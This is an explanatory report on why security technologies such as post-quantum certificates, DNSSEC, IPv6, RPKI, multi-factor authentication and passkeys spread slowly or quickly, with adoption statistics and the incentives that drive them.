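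2. Certificate authorities need new hardware. They keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant devices, whose makers have to add the new algorithms. Auditors then have to check the result.
3. The CA/Browser Forum has to approve the algorithms, and each browser maker decides separately which authorities to trust.
4. The owner of a website has to install two certificates, a new one for current browsers and an old one for everybody else. Some server software has no setting for this.
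5. Browsers and servers have to stop accepting the old signatures wherever they can.

Size is the main technical obstacle to post-quantum signatures. A first visit to a website can involve five signatures and two public keys, because the certificate authority and the public logs of issued certificates all have to sign something. Replacing every signature with the smallest version of ML-DSA adds about 15 kilobytes. Cloudflare found that the median connection that doesn't reuse an earlier key carries 8.1 kilobytes from server to browser, so the new signatures would nearly triple that amount.

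In Cloudflare's experiments, even 9 extra kilobytes slowed the start of a connection by about 15%. Chrome's limit for such slowdowns is 10%, and post-quantum key agreement has already added 4%. Some network equipment also fails when the certificates exceed 10 kilobytes, another case of ossification. Amazon researchers argued in 2024 that the delay hardly matters on a typical connection, which carries hundreds of kilobytes, but only 15.5% of the connections Cloudflare measured carried more than 100. Website owners may well switch off anything that noticeably slows their pages, so the new certificates have to shrink before browser makers can make them a default.

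Google and Cloudflare are working on a replacement called Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority adds each website's name and key to a log, then signs a summary of the whole log instead of signing every entry. The browser fetches the signed summary separately and reuses it. The website sends a proof of less than 800 bytes that its entry is in the log, plus one signature for that connection. This could be faster than today's certificates, but it requires authorities and browser makers to adopt a new system together.

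Switching off the old method may take longest. Suppose a bank installs a post-quantum certificate, but browsers still accept the old kind. An attacker with a quantum computer can still forge a certificate of the old kind for the bank. If the bank dropped its own old certificate, customers with older browsers would lose access, and the attacker could still forge one. One proposed remedy is for a website to tell browsers to insist on post-quantum certificates in future, as it can already tell them to insist on HTTPS.

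Goldberg and Voci give an earlier example of how slowly old protocols can be switched off. In 2014 researchers published an attack on SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol behind HTTPS. Operators had left SSLv3 on for compatibility, so attackers could force modern browsers and servers back to it. Switching it off everywhere took years. Once the old method is off, organisations must also replace the passwords and access tokens that crossed the old connections. Cloudflare (2026) expects the whole job to take "years, not months".

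In October 2025 no public website used a post-quantum certificate. In December 2026 the connections in Cloudflare's 73% still relied on classical certificates to identify the website. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue free post-quantum certificates by the end of March 2027, but it needs Google's approval before Chrome will trust them.

### A deadline that keeps moving

Until 2026, governments mostly planned to finish moving to post-quantum encryption between 2030 and 2035. The US and British governments had chosen 2035, Australia 2030, and the European Union 2030 for some uses and 2035 for others. Nobody knew when Q-day would come. In a 2024 survey, well over half of the experts gave at least about even odds of a quantum computer breaking RSA within 15 years.

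Estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break this encryption then fell. Researchers had thought that breaking a common form of RSA would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, using the superconducting design that Google favours. In June 2025, Craig Gidney showed that fewer than one million would be enough. At the end of March 2026, the company Oratomic estimated that a machine built from neutral atoms could break a common elliptic-curve system with 10,000. These last two figures are for different machines and different encryption systems, so comparing them exaggerates the fall. On the same day as Oratomic's estimate, Google announced a much faster quantum algorithm for the same elliptic-curve problem. It kept the algorithm secret but published a mathematical proof that it had one.

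Google responded by setting a 2029 deadline for its own migration, and in April Cloudflare set the same deadline. Both companies had focused first on protecting recorded traffic, which made sense while Q-day seemed distant. Now that it may be a few years away, they worry more about forged signatures, because a single forgotten login key or software-update key could let an attacker into a whole system.

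On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key agreement, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. Military and intelligence systems follow a separate timetable. The order also calls for rules requiring federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. These rules may matter more than the agency deadlines, because suppliers tend to sell the same products to hospitals, banks and small businesses, which the order can't bind directly.

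Goldberg and Voci, who work for Cloudflare, see a gap in the order because it doesn't define what it means to "transition" a system. An agency could add the new method, leave the old one on, and report that it had finished. By the reasoning above, its system would still be open to attack.

The deadlines for post-quantum migration moved again in December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and that three US agencies said these weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat. The next day NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, while expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

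### Did anyone move faster?

Cloudflare and Google, which are among the companies closest to the problem, are changing their systems. Cloudflare has added support for post-quantum signatures on connections to origin servers, which it had planned to do by mid-2026. In April it announced mid-2027 as its readiness date for website certificates, and it has since moved that date forward by a few months. Google is changing which certificate authority keys Chrome trusts.

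Adoption by everyone else has not visibly sped up since Cloudflare's April announcement. The share of human traffic using post-quantum encryption rose by about 15 percentage points in the five months before the announcement, helped by Apple's rollout, and by about eight in the eight months after it. That is a slowdown even allowing for the usual flattening of an adoption curve. Support among origin servers rose by about six points in the four months to February 2026 and by only about five in the next seven. These are rounded figures from one company. An operator who changed plans in the spring might not have finished by September, so an effect could still appear.

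If origin servers kept adopting post-quantum key agreement at the pace of February to September 2026, half would support it in late 2028 and 90% in about 2031. This projection is rough because it rests on two rounded figures, but both dates fall well after Cloudflare's new deadline. That deadline covers Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure, but customers decide whether to upgrade the origin servers they run.

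## Why are DNSSEC and IPv6 still incomplete after almost thirty years?

DNSSEC and IPv6 are still incomplete because each needs separate decisions by people at both ends of a connection, and most of them gain little by adopting it before others do. Browser makers, by contrast, gave most people post-quantum encryption through a software update.

### How DNSSEC checks an answer

Before a browser can open example.com, it has to find the site's numerical address. It usually asks a resolver, a server that looks up the address and keeps a copy for the next person who asks. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false address among those copies. The resolver would then send everyone looking for that site to the attacker's machine without warning.

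DNSSEC lets the resolver detect the forgery. Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part II* follows the signatures down from the root of the DNS to a single domain:

1. The resolver already has the root's public key, which came with its software.
2. The root's operators have signed a fingerprint of the key for .com. The resolver checks that signature with the root's key, and now knows which key belongs to .com.
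3. The registry that runs .com has signed a fingerprint of the key for example.com, so the resolver can trust that key too.
4. The owner of example.com has signed the site's address with that key. The resolver checks the signature and passes the address to the browser.

If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. An attacker might try to avoid this check by sending an answer with no signature, as if example.com had never adopted DNSSEC. To prevent this, registries also sign statements about which domains don't use DNSSEC, and a resolver accepts an unsigned answer only if it has such a statement for that domain.

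DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the owner has signed the domain and the user's resolver checks the signature. About 99% of users in Ghana have resolvers that check signatures, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*, but the .gh registry hasn't signed, so no .gh name has a complete chain to the root. Pakistan's registry has signed .pk, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan in October 2026 found a complete chain for just one of 158,561 domains. Another 1,230 had signatures, but .pk held no fingerprint of their keys, so step 3 failed.

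### What did the 34% measure?

A July 2025 column in The Register said that DNSSEC had reached only 34% deployment after 28 years. Slashdot's *DNS Security is Important But DNSSEC May Be a Failed Experiment* summarised the column and traced the number to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet.

The Internet Society's *Enabling Technologies* charts the share of country registries that have signed with DNSSEC and APNIC's worldwide rate of DNSSEC checking. The 34% is almost certainly the rate of checking, which APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) defines as the proportion of users whose resolvers check signatures. It can't be the share of registries that have signed, because the column put the share of country domains without DNSSEC at about 30%.

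The 34% therefore measures users rather than signed domains. The column compared it with 96% for HTTPS, which is a share of the thousand most popular websites. DNSSEC would look much worse if both figures counted websites. SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* lists google.com, youtube.com, facebook.com, wikipedia.org and amazon.com among the unsigned domains.

Newer sources report signing and checking separately. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* gives 2025 figures for both, Whisper Security counted signed names under generic endings such as .com, and TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports what Cloudflare sees at its public resolver.

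| What is counted | Date | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users whose resolvers check signatures | 2025 | 36% |
| Domains with a signed link from their registry | 2025 | 7% |
| Names under generic endings, signed | 2025 | 4.7% |
| The same, among the million most popular sites | 2025 | 12.6% |
| Queries to Cloudflare's resolver about signed domains | September 2026 | 10.4% |
| Queries to Cloudflare's resolver validated end to end | September 2026 | 0.54% |

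The figure in the last row is so low partly because few of the devices and servers that query Cloudflare request DNSSEC data. Most rely on the resolver to check it, so an attacker can still tamper with answers between the resolver and the user.

Checking is well ahead of signing because fewer people have to act. An internet provider that turns on checking covers all its customers, and much of the worldwide checking rate comes from large public resolvers such as Google's. This also helps explain why a rich country isn't necessarily ahead of a poor one. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, puts the checking rate for Africa at 53%, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. Signing, by contrast, requires somebody to sign each of about 380 million domain names. It hasn't yet reached 10%, so it has no 10-to-90 time.

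### Thirty years of IPv6

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. IPv6 uses 128 bits, enough that nobody expects to run out. It changed little else, so its history shows how long it takes to replace a basic protocol while the old one still works.

Ford reports that Google's measure of IPv6 use reached 50.10% on 28 March 2026. APNIC's measure was 42% a month later. The four-source average of 43% also includes Cloudflare and Facebook. If it is a simple average, those two must average about 40%.

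Growth has slowed. APNIC's measure rose from about 25% in June 2020 to 42% in April 2026, or roughly three percentage points a year. One reader of APNIC's article on the milestone estimated that growth had peaked at about five points a year before 2018. At three points a year, adoption would reach 90% in about 2042. A logistic curve through the same two figures reaches 90% in about 2045 and takes 33 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about five and a half for HTTPS page loads. These dates are rough, since one large country could move the total by several points.

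IPv6 adoption also varies widely between countries. Ford puts France at 73%, India at 72% and Saudi Arabia at 65%, but Italy at 17%, Spain at 10% and Egypt at 4%. Differences in technical skill don't explain this very well. In 2020, APNIC found IPv6 well established on the main consumer networks in Belgium, Germany, Greece, France and Switzerland, but not in Sweden or Denmark, which were among the leaders in DNSSEC checking. Switzerland was the only country on both lists. Operators with similar customers and equipment had made different choices.

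### Why it pays to wait

A simple model shows why a domain owner might reasonably leave DNSSEC alone. Suppose signing would be worth b a year to the owner if every visitor's resolver checked signatures, and that it costs c a year. If only a share v of visitors have such resolvers, signing pays when

v × b > c

With v at 36%, the full benefit has to be about 2.8 times the cost. A resolver operator makes the same calculation using the share of queries that concern signed domains. With that share at about 10%, the benefit of checking if every domain were signed would have to be roughly ten times the cost. The required ratio falls for each side as the other adopts, but neither has much reason to start. Educated Guesswork calls this a collective action problem.

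The model leaves out people who adopt on principle, and it rests on the assumption that whoever bears the burden of adoption also benefits, which is often false. A resolver operator, for example, handles larger answers and extra connections for the benefit of its users, who can't tell whether it is checking DNSSEC signatures. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) argues that for routine browsing, the browser has to verify the site separately anyway.

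Most of the benefit of adopting IPv6 comes only after almost everyone else has adopted it. A computer that has only IPv4 can't talk directly to one that has only IPv6, so a company that adds IPv6 has to keep IPv4 running for everyone who hasn't moved, and pay for both. It can't save money by switching IPv4 off until almost nobody needs it, and the earliest adopters have been waiting decades for the rest to move.

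Signing a domain also creates a new way for its owner to take it offline by mistake. Owners usually have two DNSSEC keys, one to sign the records and another to sign the first key. To replace the second key, they have to get the new key's fingerprint into the registry's records and wait for cached copies of the old fingerprint to expire. If they get the order wrong, resolvers that check signatures will reject the real site as a forgery.

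Registries make such mistakes too. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, which runs Germany's .de, published faulty signatures during a routine key change. Cloudflare's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (2026) reports that this made millions of domains unreachable, and DENIC says the disruption lasted about three hours. Two months later a failed key change took down Albania's .al. *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) explains that Cloudflare got .al names working again by setting its resolver to skip DNSSEC checks for all of them, which also removed their protection.

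In both cases, customers whose provider checked DNSSEC signatures lost access to sites that still worked for people whose resolvers ignored DNSSEC, and they were likely to blame the provider. Browser makers have similar worries about checking signatures themselves. In an old Chrome experiment, 4–5% of users couldn't look up a harmless but unusual type of DNS record, probably because equipment on their networks interfered.

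Careful preparation can make it safe to change a signing key, but few domain owners can prepare for an outage as ICANN does. ICANN replaced the root's signing key on 11 October 2026, which affected every resolver that checks signatures. The change finished on schedule, though JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays reports of problems on some systems. The previous change, in 2018, also went fairly smoothly, after a year's delay.

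A lack of engineers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to DNSSEC. CircleID describes a survey of 905 domains in which 33.8% of government domains outside the US signing mandate used DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands'. The sample was hand-picked, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but cloud companies could certainly sign their domains if they wanted to. AI that handled keys reliably would reduce the labour and the risk of an outage. It would do less to increase the small benefit of signing, which is probably the bigger problem for cloud companies.

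Each technology also has a substitute that removes the urgency of adopting it. For IPv6, the substitute is address sharing. A home router lets all the devices in a house use one IPv4 address, and many internet providers now put large numbers of customers behind a single address. APNIC estimates that about 30 billion devices share some 3 billion addresses. Sharing addresses adds complexity and cost, but each provider can do it without waiting for anyone else.

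HTTPS is a substitute for DNSSEC. If a false DNS answer sends a browser to an attacker's machine, the attacker has no valid certificate for the real site, so the browser refuses to connect. HTTPS was also available first, and a website owner who installed a certificate immediately benefited with every browser that supported HTTPS.

### Is DNSSEC worth finishing?

Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, has argued that the internet industry could "just drop DNSSEC and move on". In 2024, a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures, and 3.2% of queries were for signed domains, so he estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups, while HTTPS covered almost all web requests. Huston admits that he is being deliberately provocative, and he ends by asking how engineers could make a secure DNS simpler and faster. But he thinks three decades of urging operators to adopt DNSSEC have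 failed because most of them have weighed the costs and benefits correctly.

The 1% figure is somewhat out of date. The same multiplication with the newer figures in the table gives almost 4%, though it assumes that people whose resolvers check signatures visit signed domains as often as everyone else. Both results are very low for a technology of this age.

Edward Lewis, who helped design DNSSEC, agrees with Huston about the economics but also blames the design. In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, Lewis (2024) recalls that engineers in the 1990s didn't trust servers connected to the internet to keep a secret key, so they had domain owners sign every answer in advance on a separate machine. This made it awkward to prove that a name doesn't exist, since nobody can sign a denial in advance for every possible name. The designers also expected adoption to spread upwards from individual domains,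 with the root signing last. Instead, over 90% of the zones at the top are signed, compared with fewer than 10% of those below them. Lewis thinks DNSSEC's supporters should treat the low uptake as criticism of the design and ask operators why they stay away, instead of assuming that operators need more education.

Other defenders think DNSSEC's reputation is out of date. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), which more than 60 people in the industry endorsed, objects that critics still cite an essay from 2015 and a list of outages going back to 2009. The objection to the list is fair, because a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. SIDN reports that DNSSEC works without causing problems in its own .nl domain, where 62% of names had signatures in autumn 2024 and about 61% of queries came from resolvers that check them.

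The best argument from DNSSEC's defenders is that it protects the process of issuing HTTPS certificates. A certificate authority relies on the DNS when it checks that an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who can feed the authority a false answer may get a genuine certificate for somebody else's site, which browsers would accept. DNSSEC prevents this attack. According to a post on Hacker News, since March 2026 certificate authorities have had to check the signatures of any domain that has them. For this attack v is therefore effectively 100%, so signing a domain can be worthwhile even if no visitor's resolver ever checks the signatures.

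Email is another exception, because DNSSEC can stop an attacker from diverting messages or stripping their encryption on the way to a mail server. Google and Microsoft haven't signed their main domains, but SIDN notes that both have set up signed addresses for receiving mail. Huston seems right that HTTPS has made DNSSEC mostly redundant for ordinary browsing. But domain owners who worry about forged certificates or intercepted mail have a good reason to sign now, and they don't need everyone else to sign too.

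### Where adoption went faster

If poor incentives hold these technologies back, adoption should speed up where the incentives change. The Dutch and Swedish registries changed them by giving discounts on signed domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public. A registrar with 100,000 customers can sign all their domains with the same software and collect the discount on each one, and most of the customers never have to make a decision.

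DNSSEC adoption in Sweden and the Netherlands is far above normal. Around 2022, 53% of names under Sweden's .se were signed, compared with 2.8% under .com, and Educated Guesswork says the discounts are probably the reason. In 2024, the figures were 62% for the Netherlands' .nl and about 5% for .com. The effect of the discounts is hard to isolate, because the registries that offered them were also enthusiastic about DNSSEC in other ways. Switzerland's .ch had reached almost a third by 2022, and Educated Guesswork had no explanation for it.

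Several country registries, including the Swedish, Swiss and Czech ones, have since automated the hardest part of a key change. The owner's server publishes the new fingerprint, signed with the old key, and the registry retrieves it. CircleID reports few support requests and satisfied customers. The registries for .com, .net and .org can't offer this without ICANN's approval, which they were still waiting for in August 2026. Since .com alone accounts for 42% of all domain names, that approval could matter more than campaigns aimed at domain owners.

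India moved to IPv6 quickly because of Reliance Jio, which had no older network to maintain when it opened its mobile service to the public in 2016. Jio needed addresses for hundreds of millions of phones. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and addresses and wanted to recover that investment. A newcomer would have had to buy scarce IPv4 addresses or build much larger address-sharing systems, so APNIC considers IPv6 the cheaper choice for a company in that position. Jio still had to connect its customers to the IPv4 internet, but it could build its network around IPv6 from the start.

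Jio can't account for all of India's 72%, and established operators in France and Germany have moved to IPv6 too. Still, India shows that IPv6 can spread quickly when the company making the decision also gets the savings. India's example is less encouraging for hardening, because most of the world's vulnerable systems belong to people who would have to change something they already own.

### Why RPKI spread faster

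The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects internet routing, and its underlying design resembles that of DNSSEC. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks traditionally accepted these announcements without verifying them. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country, but accidentally announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world and took the site offline for about two hours.

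With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record naming the network that may announce those addresses. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. As with DNSSEC, one group has to sign and another has to check.

The regional address registries began offering RPKI in 2011. In May 2024, about 13 years later, the network-monitoring company Kentik reported that signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes for the first time. By comparison, DNSSEC had reached 7% of domains 15 years after the root was signed. Networks have been uneven in checking routes against these records, but many of the largest international carriers now reject invalid routes.

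RPKI had several advantages. Fewer than 100,000 networks exchange routes on the public internet, while there are hundreds of millions of domains. A network can create its record on its registry's website, and the registry manages the keys. When a large carrier starts rejecting bad routes, it shields smaller networks that get their routes through it, even if they do nothing themselves.

Mistakes with RPKI also usually do less damage than mistakes with DNSSEC. If a network's RPKI record expires, other networks normally treat its routes as unsigned and keep using them, whereas an expired DNSSEC signature makes a domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. A wrong RPKI record can still cut a network off, though. RPKI also has no convenient substitute, because HTTPS can stop a hijacker from impersonating a website but can't bring the lost traffic back.

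RPKI gives less protection than its adoption figure suggests. Checking the origin of a route catches most accidents like the one in Pakistan, but an attacker can forge an announcement that names the correct network as its origin. In 2020, APNIC thought such filtering made deliberate hijacking only marginally harder. RPKI spread faster than DNSSEC partly because its designers put off the harder problem of verifying the whole path.

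## How fast does multi-factor authentication spread when it is optional, and when it is required?

Very few people turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA) while it was optional, even though large services usually offer it free. DNSSEC and IPv6 spread slowly partly because adopters gain little until others join them, but someone who turns on MFA for an email account is better protected right away, whatever other people do.

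### Which forms stop a fake login page?

MFA, which some companies call two-factor authentication or two-step verification, comes in several forms.

- The service texts a code to the user's phone.
- An app on the phone generates a code that changes every 30 seconds or so.
- The service sends a prompt to the phone, and the user taps to approve the login.
- The user plugs in a hardware security key and touches it.
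- The user unlocks a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager, with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey usually replaces the password as well.

The first three protect against someone who has only a stolen password, but a fake login page can defeat them. Suppose a customer follows a link to a copy of their bank's website and types in their password. The attacker's software immediately enters it on the real site, and the bank texts the customer a code. The customer types the code into the fake page, and the software enters that on the real site too. App codes fail in the same way. So do prompts, because the customer thinks they are approving their own login. Text messages are also vulnerable to what X's *Account Security* calls SIM-hijacking, in which an attacker takes over the victim's phone number and receives the codes directly.

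Security keys and passkeys resist fake pages because the user never has a code to give away:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, the device creates a pair of keys for that website's domain. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private one.
2. At each login, the site sends a random challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the domain of the page that is actually open.
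4. The device signs the challenge only if it has a key for that domain.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake page, the domain in step 3 belongs to the attacker, so the device has no key for it. Security specialists call these two forms phishing-resistant, where phishing means tricking people into handing over their login details.

### When people can choose

Twitter, now X, published some of the clearest figures on voluntary adoption. In the second half of 2020, 2.3% of active accounts had any form of MFA, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). A year later, Twitter put the share at 2.6%. A logistic curve through those two figures takes about 35 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and doesn't reach 10% until about 2033. The 35-year estimate is very rough, since rounding alone allows anything from 26 to 53 years.

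Most of these few adopters used text messages, the weakest form of MFA. Silversurfer reposted Twitter's figures for late 2020 on a security forum in *Twitter reveals surprisingly low two-factor auth (2FA) adoption rate*. Of the accounts with MFA, 79.6% used text messages, 30.9% an app and 0.5% a security key, and some had more than one. Only about one in 8,700 of all active accounts had a security key.

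Businesses did only slightly better. Many companies use Microsoft's login service for their staff. Alex Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, reported in *Introducing security defaults* (2020) that on the most optimistic measure about 9% of users in organisations ever logged in with MFA, despite years of marketing. Weinert's explanation was that small businesses and individual developers just want to get their email or first application working, and "won’t configure security settings until they’ve been hacked".

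In December 2021, 22% of customers of the same service had strong authentication, according to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2022). By 2024, 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, which cites Microsoft's annual report. If those figures are comparable, they imply a 10-to-90 time of about 12 years. But they may not be comparable, and they don't reflect purely voluntary adoption, because Microsoft had begun turning MFA on for new customers in 2019.

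### When the provider decides

In 2021 Google began enrolling users in MFA automatically. Fortune (2021) reported that October that the company would enrol 150 million accounts by the end of the year and require YouTube creators to turn MFA on by 1 November. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and required MFA for over two million creators. The second step was a prompt on another device, according to Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*. Google says billions of people use its products, so the automatic enrolment reached fewer than a tenth of them.

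In October 2019, Microsoft began giving new organisations a package called security defaults, which makes everyone register for MFA, asks for it when a login looks unusual, and switches off old login methods that can't support it. By May 2022, more than 30 million organisations had the package (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). Microsoft then started extending it to existing customers who had never changed their security settings, which would cover another 60 million accounts. Administrators could delay for 14 days or opt out, and users had a further 14 days to register. Microsoft reports that 94% of 20 million customers on free plans kept the package on.

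GitHub, where millions of programmers store and share code, decided to require multi-factor authentication. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account may be able to slip malicious code into software that many other people use. GitHub announced the plan in May 2022 and began enrolling people in groups on 13 March 2023, starting with those whose accounts an attacker could use to do the most damage (GitHub, *Raising the bar for software security*, 2023). By April 2024, nearly 95% of the contributors told to enrol in 2023 had done so (GitHub, *Securing millions of developers through 2FA*, 2024).

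The 95% excludes people whom GitHub hadn't yet told to enrol. Among all active contributors, the number with MFA rose by 54% in relative terms. For example, if 20% had used MFA before, about 31% would have used it afterwards.

In August 2024 Microsoft announced a stricter rule that people who manage systems on Azure, its cloud computing service, must use MFA and cannot opt out. Enforcement began that October, and by March 2025 it covered logins to Azure's main management website for all customers, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. Customers with complicated systems could postpone it until the end of September 2025.

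Microsoft took longer to enforce the rule for command-line tools and automated scripts, starting in October 2025 and letting customers delay until July 2026. Microsoft explains that some companies run automated jobs through accounts meant for people. A script can't approve a prompt on a phone, so someone has to find each of these jobs and move it to another kind of account. The rule doesn't cover government clouds or people who only use a website hosted on Azure.

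The US government also set a deadline, but many agencies missed it. *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, President Biden's order of 12 May 2021, gave civilian agencies 180 days to adopt MFA. A year later, only 13 agencies out of dozens had fully deployed it, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

The difference is probably because GitHub and Microsoft control the login page and can refuse anyone who hasn't enrolled, whereas the White House could only tell each agency to change its own systems, many of them old. Agencies also had staff for whom the usual method didn't work. The Department of Agriculture couldn't rely only on government smart cards for some of its staff, so it gave them phishing-resistant logins based on the same standards as passkeys (CISA, *USDA Releases Success Story Detailing the Implementation of Phishing-Resistant Multifactor Authentication*, 2024).

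### How much did account takeovers fall?

Among the people Google enrolled, compromised accounts fell by 50%. Organisations with Microsoft's security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft customers overall. On Microsoft's consumer accounts, such as those for Xbox and Outlook, the rate of compromise fell by a factor of six between 2014 and 2019. Weinert credits this to the ability to challenge users when a login looked risky. GitHub reported no figure for account takeovers, and Microsoft's announcements about Azure administrators don't include a before-and-after comparison.

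These reductions are large, but smaller than the figure companies usually advertise. Weinert wrote in 2022 that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no MFA. If about 9% of users had it, as in 2020, then an account with MFA was roughly a hundred times less likely to be hacked. But people who choose MFA are probably more careful in other ways, such as not reusing passwords, so MFA doesn't explain the whole difference. The results from Google and Microsoft are probably a better guide to what happens when a company enrols people who never asked for it. The 80% reduction still can't be attributed to MFA alone, because security defaults also switch off the old login methods that attackers used to guess passwords.

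Counting every form of MFA as adoption can overstate how well people are protected. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) cites Microsoft data in which more than 97% of attacks on logins were password guessing, which any second factor should usually stop. Among the rest, attackers stole session tokens about ten times as often as they used fake login pages. A session token keeps someone logged in, like the cookies that Firesheep collected, so a thief who has one can skip the login, even if the account uses a passkey. Passkeys do prevent attacks in which someone who already has the password sends repeated prompts until a tired user approves one.

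The 97% is a share of attempts, and guessing is so cheap to automate that it says little about which attacks succeed.

### How far have passkeys spread?

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. One person can have dozens, so they protect far fewer people or accounts. The Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries. The survey's result for regular use comes from Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*. The Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) collected data from nine large services, including Amazon, Google and TikTok. The remaining figures come from users of the password manager Dashlane, as reported in Muncaster's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026).

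| What is counted | Date | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who have enabled a passkey on at least some accounts | April 2026 | 75% |
| People who use passkeys most of the time or whenever possible | April 2026 | 49% |
| Dashlane users with at least one passkey | 2026 | 57% |
| Accounts at nine large services with a passkey | 2025 | 36% |
| Sign-ins at those services that use a passkey | 2025 | 26% |
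| Logins to Google, in Dashlane's data | 2026 | 28% |
| Logins to eBay, in Dashlane's data | 2026 | 8% |

The share of accounts with a passkey is about half the share of people who have enabled one. The figures for people are probably high, because the survey took place online among adults who regularly log in to accounts, and Dashlane's users care enough about passwords to install a password manager.

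Dashlane's figure rose from 40% to 57% in a year, which implies a 10-to-90 time of a little over six years. The share of page loads using HTTPS grew at a similar pace, but a person with one passkey may still use a password everywhere else.

Passkeys are also spreading at work. In a FIDO Alliance survey, 68% of organisations with at least 500 employees said they were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff, though that figure includes small trials. In a survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products, 43% of security professionals still logged in to work with a password, although 87% knew about passkeys (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

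### What holds people back

Software support is no longer the main obstacle to passkey adoption on large consumer services. At the nine services in the Passkey Index, 93% of accounts could have had a passkey in 2025, but only 36% did. Logging in was also more convenient with a passkey. It took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 for traditional MFA, and 93% of attempts succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. But users have to set up the passkey first, usually when they are trying to do something else.

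A provider can remove much of that effort by changing a default. Google made passkeys the default login for personal accounts in late 2023, and its passkey logins grew by 352%, according to Help Net Security's *Passwordless adoption moves from hype to habit*. Microsoft did the same for new accounts in May 2025, and its passwordless logins rose by 120%, according to SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications*. Both started from a low base, so the increases are less dramatic than they sound.

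Enrolling people in MFA by default doesn't help them when they lose their phone. Many passkeys are now backed up to an Apple, Google or password-manager account, but the owner still has to get back into that account. If 1% of the 150 million people Google enrolled in MFA lost their second factor in a year, 1.5 million would need another way to prove who they were. Services therefore tend to keep a password or texted code as a fallback, which attackers can use too. As with old certificates after a post-quantum upgrade, the strong method gives only part of its protection until the service switches off the weak one.

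Lockouts are common enough to matter. GitHub says that checking on users 28 days after they set up MFA helped 25% of them fix a mistake or replace something they had lost. Shared and locked-down devices are another problem. A passkey on a family tablet may open the account for anyone who knows the tablet's PIN, and GitHub notes that some programmers have no phone or can't install software on the computer they use. Old applications are a third problem because many accept only a password, and their owners must rewrite or replace them before requiring anything stronger.

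Better engineering can reduce the support work that lockouts create. GitHub redesigned its enrolment and recovery pages before the deadline, and support requests about MFA fell by a third even as more people used it. Recovery cases that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%. Between 2014 and 2019, Microsoft raised the share of consumers who could recover a password without help from under 20% to over 90%. AI could plausibly help further by handling more recovery requests and rewriting old applications. But a service still has to decide whether someone who says they have lost their phone owns the account, and if it makes recovery too easy, attackers will use it.

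Employers can require MFA more easily than consumer services can, because they can give staff new devices and verify their identities in person. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA covers 99.97% of user-device pairs inside the company. Few consumer services require passkeys. The cryptocurrency exchange Gemini has required them since May 2025, and LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users.

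## How fast is memory-unsafe code being replaced, by people and by AI?

People mostly leave old memory-unsafe code alone and write new code in safer languages. On Android, this approach cut memory errors from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. AI can now translate old code, and in May 2026 one engineer used it to move more than half a million lines to Rust in 11 days. But a translation protects nobody until maintainers adopt it and users install it, which can take much longer than writing it.

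### What is a memory error?

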